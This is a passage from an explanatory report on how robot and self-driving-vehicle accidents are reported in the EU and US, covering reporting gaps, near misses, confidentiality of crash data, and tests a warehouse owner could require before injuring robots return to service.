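Industrial robots will fall under separate rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk regime. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Commission must instead add matching requirements to the machinery rules, including one on reporting serious incidents, and that these must apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover only robots in which AI performs a safety function or is itself the regulated product. Until the requirements apply, European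 employers must still report serious workplace accidents under national law.

### Injuries and near misses that nobody has to report

The loader's broken ankle could easily go unreported. If a hospital treats her without admitting her, her employer doesn't have to call OSHA. The robot isn't a road vehicle, so NHTSA's order doesn't apply either. The injury may appear only in the company's log and a compensation claim.

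A humanoid that kicks a child at a public show falls outside all three American schemes, because the child isn't an employee and the robot is neither a vehicle nor a medical device. Consumer-product law may cover a robot sold to households, but probably not one hired out for shows. Winfield and colleagues learned that a security robot had bruised a child's leg in a shopping mall only because the national press reported it.

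Pavement delivery robots probably fall outside NHTSA's order too, because it defines a motor vehicle as one made primarily for use on public roads. A robotaxi company has to report a crash if its vehicle hits and damages a delivery robot on the street, but the delivery robot's operator doesn't have to report knocking over a pedestrian on the pavement unless a local permit requires it.

Near misses are mostly absent as well. The FDA's rule is the exception, since it covers dangerous malfunctions that hurt nobody. NHTSA's order requires a physical impact, so Waymo didn't have to report when its robotaxis passed stopped school buses. In NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), the agency declined to add near misses or fleet mileage because of the burden on companies. It describes the order as an early warning of defects rather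 than a way to compare companies, and it can ask for mileage when it investigates. Collecting every near miss could swamp the agency, but a short list of serious ones, such as passing a stopped school bus, would be much easier to handle.

The agency also declined to require independent verification, which it said would delay the reports. Avoiding delay is a good reason to accept an unverified first report, but not to leave later ones unchecked. Cruise left the dragging of a pedestrian out of its first reports, and Tesla had trouble identifying which crashes happened with its system on. NHTSA says that under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes classed driver assistance as self-driving, or self-driving as driver assistance. That error misstates the autonomy setting, one of the six facts in the minimum record.

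**Voluntary collections** fill some of these gaps. Anyone can submit cases to the public AI Incident Database, whose editors rely mainly on news stories. It can include the child at the show and the pensioner on the pavement, so it is useful for finding kinds of accident that no regulator collects. It can't be used to calculate an injury rate, because it has no exposure figures and journalists choose stories for interest. It may also repeat journalists' mistakes, perhaps including the claim, which police denied, that the South Korean packing robot mistook a man for a box of peppers.

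NIOSH and several US states investigate some workplace deaths in much more depth. Employers take part voluntarily and the published reports are anonymous, which may encourage people to be frank, but the investigators see few cases.

### Open data and trade secrets

Companies that report a crash to NHTSA may ask the agency to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was within its approved operating conditions, and the written description of the crash. These facts are among the most useful for recognising a late failure. Without them, an outsider can't tell whether a crash followed an update or happened in conditions the vehicle wasn't approved for.

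The companies have a reasonable case for keeping the descriptions confidential. A detailed description could show competitors how the software makes decisions, and companies may write vaguely if lawyers could use a frank description in court. NHTSA still receives the full text, so confidentiality doesn't prevent the agency from finding a defect.

Confidentiality prevents others from checking NHTSA's work. NHTSA says federal law doesn't allow it to give confidential material even to state governments, although states decide where many of these vehicles may drive. Those who raised concerns about confidentiality or the accuracy of the public reports included Consumer Reports, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the transport departments of Texas and Virginia. NHTSA replied that it had limited what companies can claim as confidential and would keep reviewing whether it could release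 more.

Waymo and several other companies published their crash descriptions while Tesla redacted its own, which weakens the argument that secrecy is necessary. A compromise would be to publish yes-or-no answers to a few questions about every crash, such as whether visibility was poor, whether the software had changed in the 30 days before it, and whether the system had given an alarm. These answers would not reveal how the software works.

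The EU is having a similar argument about a public database of AI systems. In *AI Omnibus deal*, the digital-rights group EDRi objects that companies will have to put less information about their systems in it. The database doesn't record accidents, but an investigator could use it to find out what a robot's maker had claimed about the robot.

### Conditions for return to service

Before testing any fix, the owner should reproduce the accident with a dummy, using the same dirty window, speed and load. If the robot stops in time, the investigators have missed something, and passing the same test after a repair would not show that the repair worked.

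The fix must then work in the condition that caused the injury, so the owner should test the repaired robot with the scanner window as dirty as it can get before the scanner switches the robot off. Suppose the scanner's range is then 1.8 metres. At the old speed of 1.5 metres per second, the robot would stop about 20 centimetres short of someone standing still, but it would hit someone walking towards it. Undoing the causes of this accident is therefore not enough. At 0.8 metres per second, the robot and a person walking towards it at 1 metre per second would together cover about 1.7 metres before the robot stopped, so this speed limit would protect someone standing still or walking at that pace.

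The owner could allow the robots back into the bay when:

- they stop in time in repeated trials with the dirty window, including trials with a heavy pallet and a moving dummy;
- the old tests still pass, in case the fix has introduced a new fault;
- someone has checked the software version and speed limit on all 50 robots, not just the one that hit her;
- the dispatch software refuses to send a robot into the bay at more than 0.8 metres per second, even when a tester tries to make it;
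- a named person who isn't responsible for deliveries has approved the return and written down what would end it.

The owner should return only a few robots to service at first. A month without incidents is weak evidence that the fix worked, because a robot with a dirty window may meet someone in the bay only a few times a year. NHTSA asks Tesla for both the expected and the actual reduction in crashes from each change it made. The owner could similarly predict how many window warnings and late stops the fix should prevent, then compare the prediction with the logs.

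Sometimes investigators can't find the cause, perhaps because someone restarted the robot and erased the log. The robots may then return to service only behind a safeguard that would have prevented the injury whatever the cause. In the loading bay, that means a fence with a gate that cuts the robots' power when someone opens it. This may be expensive, but without knowing the cause, the owner can't show that a cheaper fix would work.
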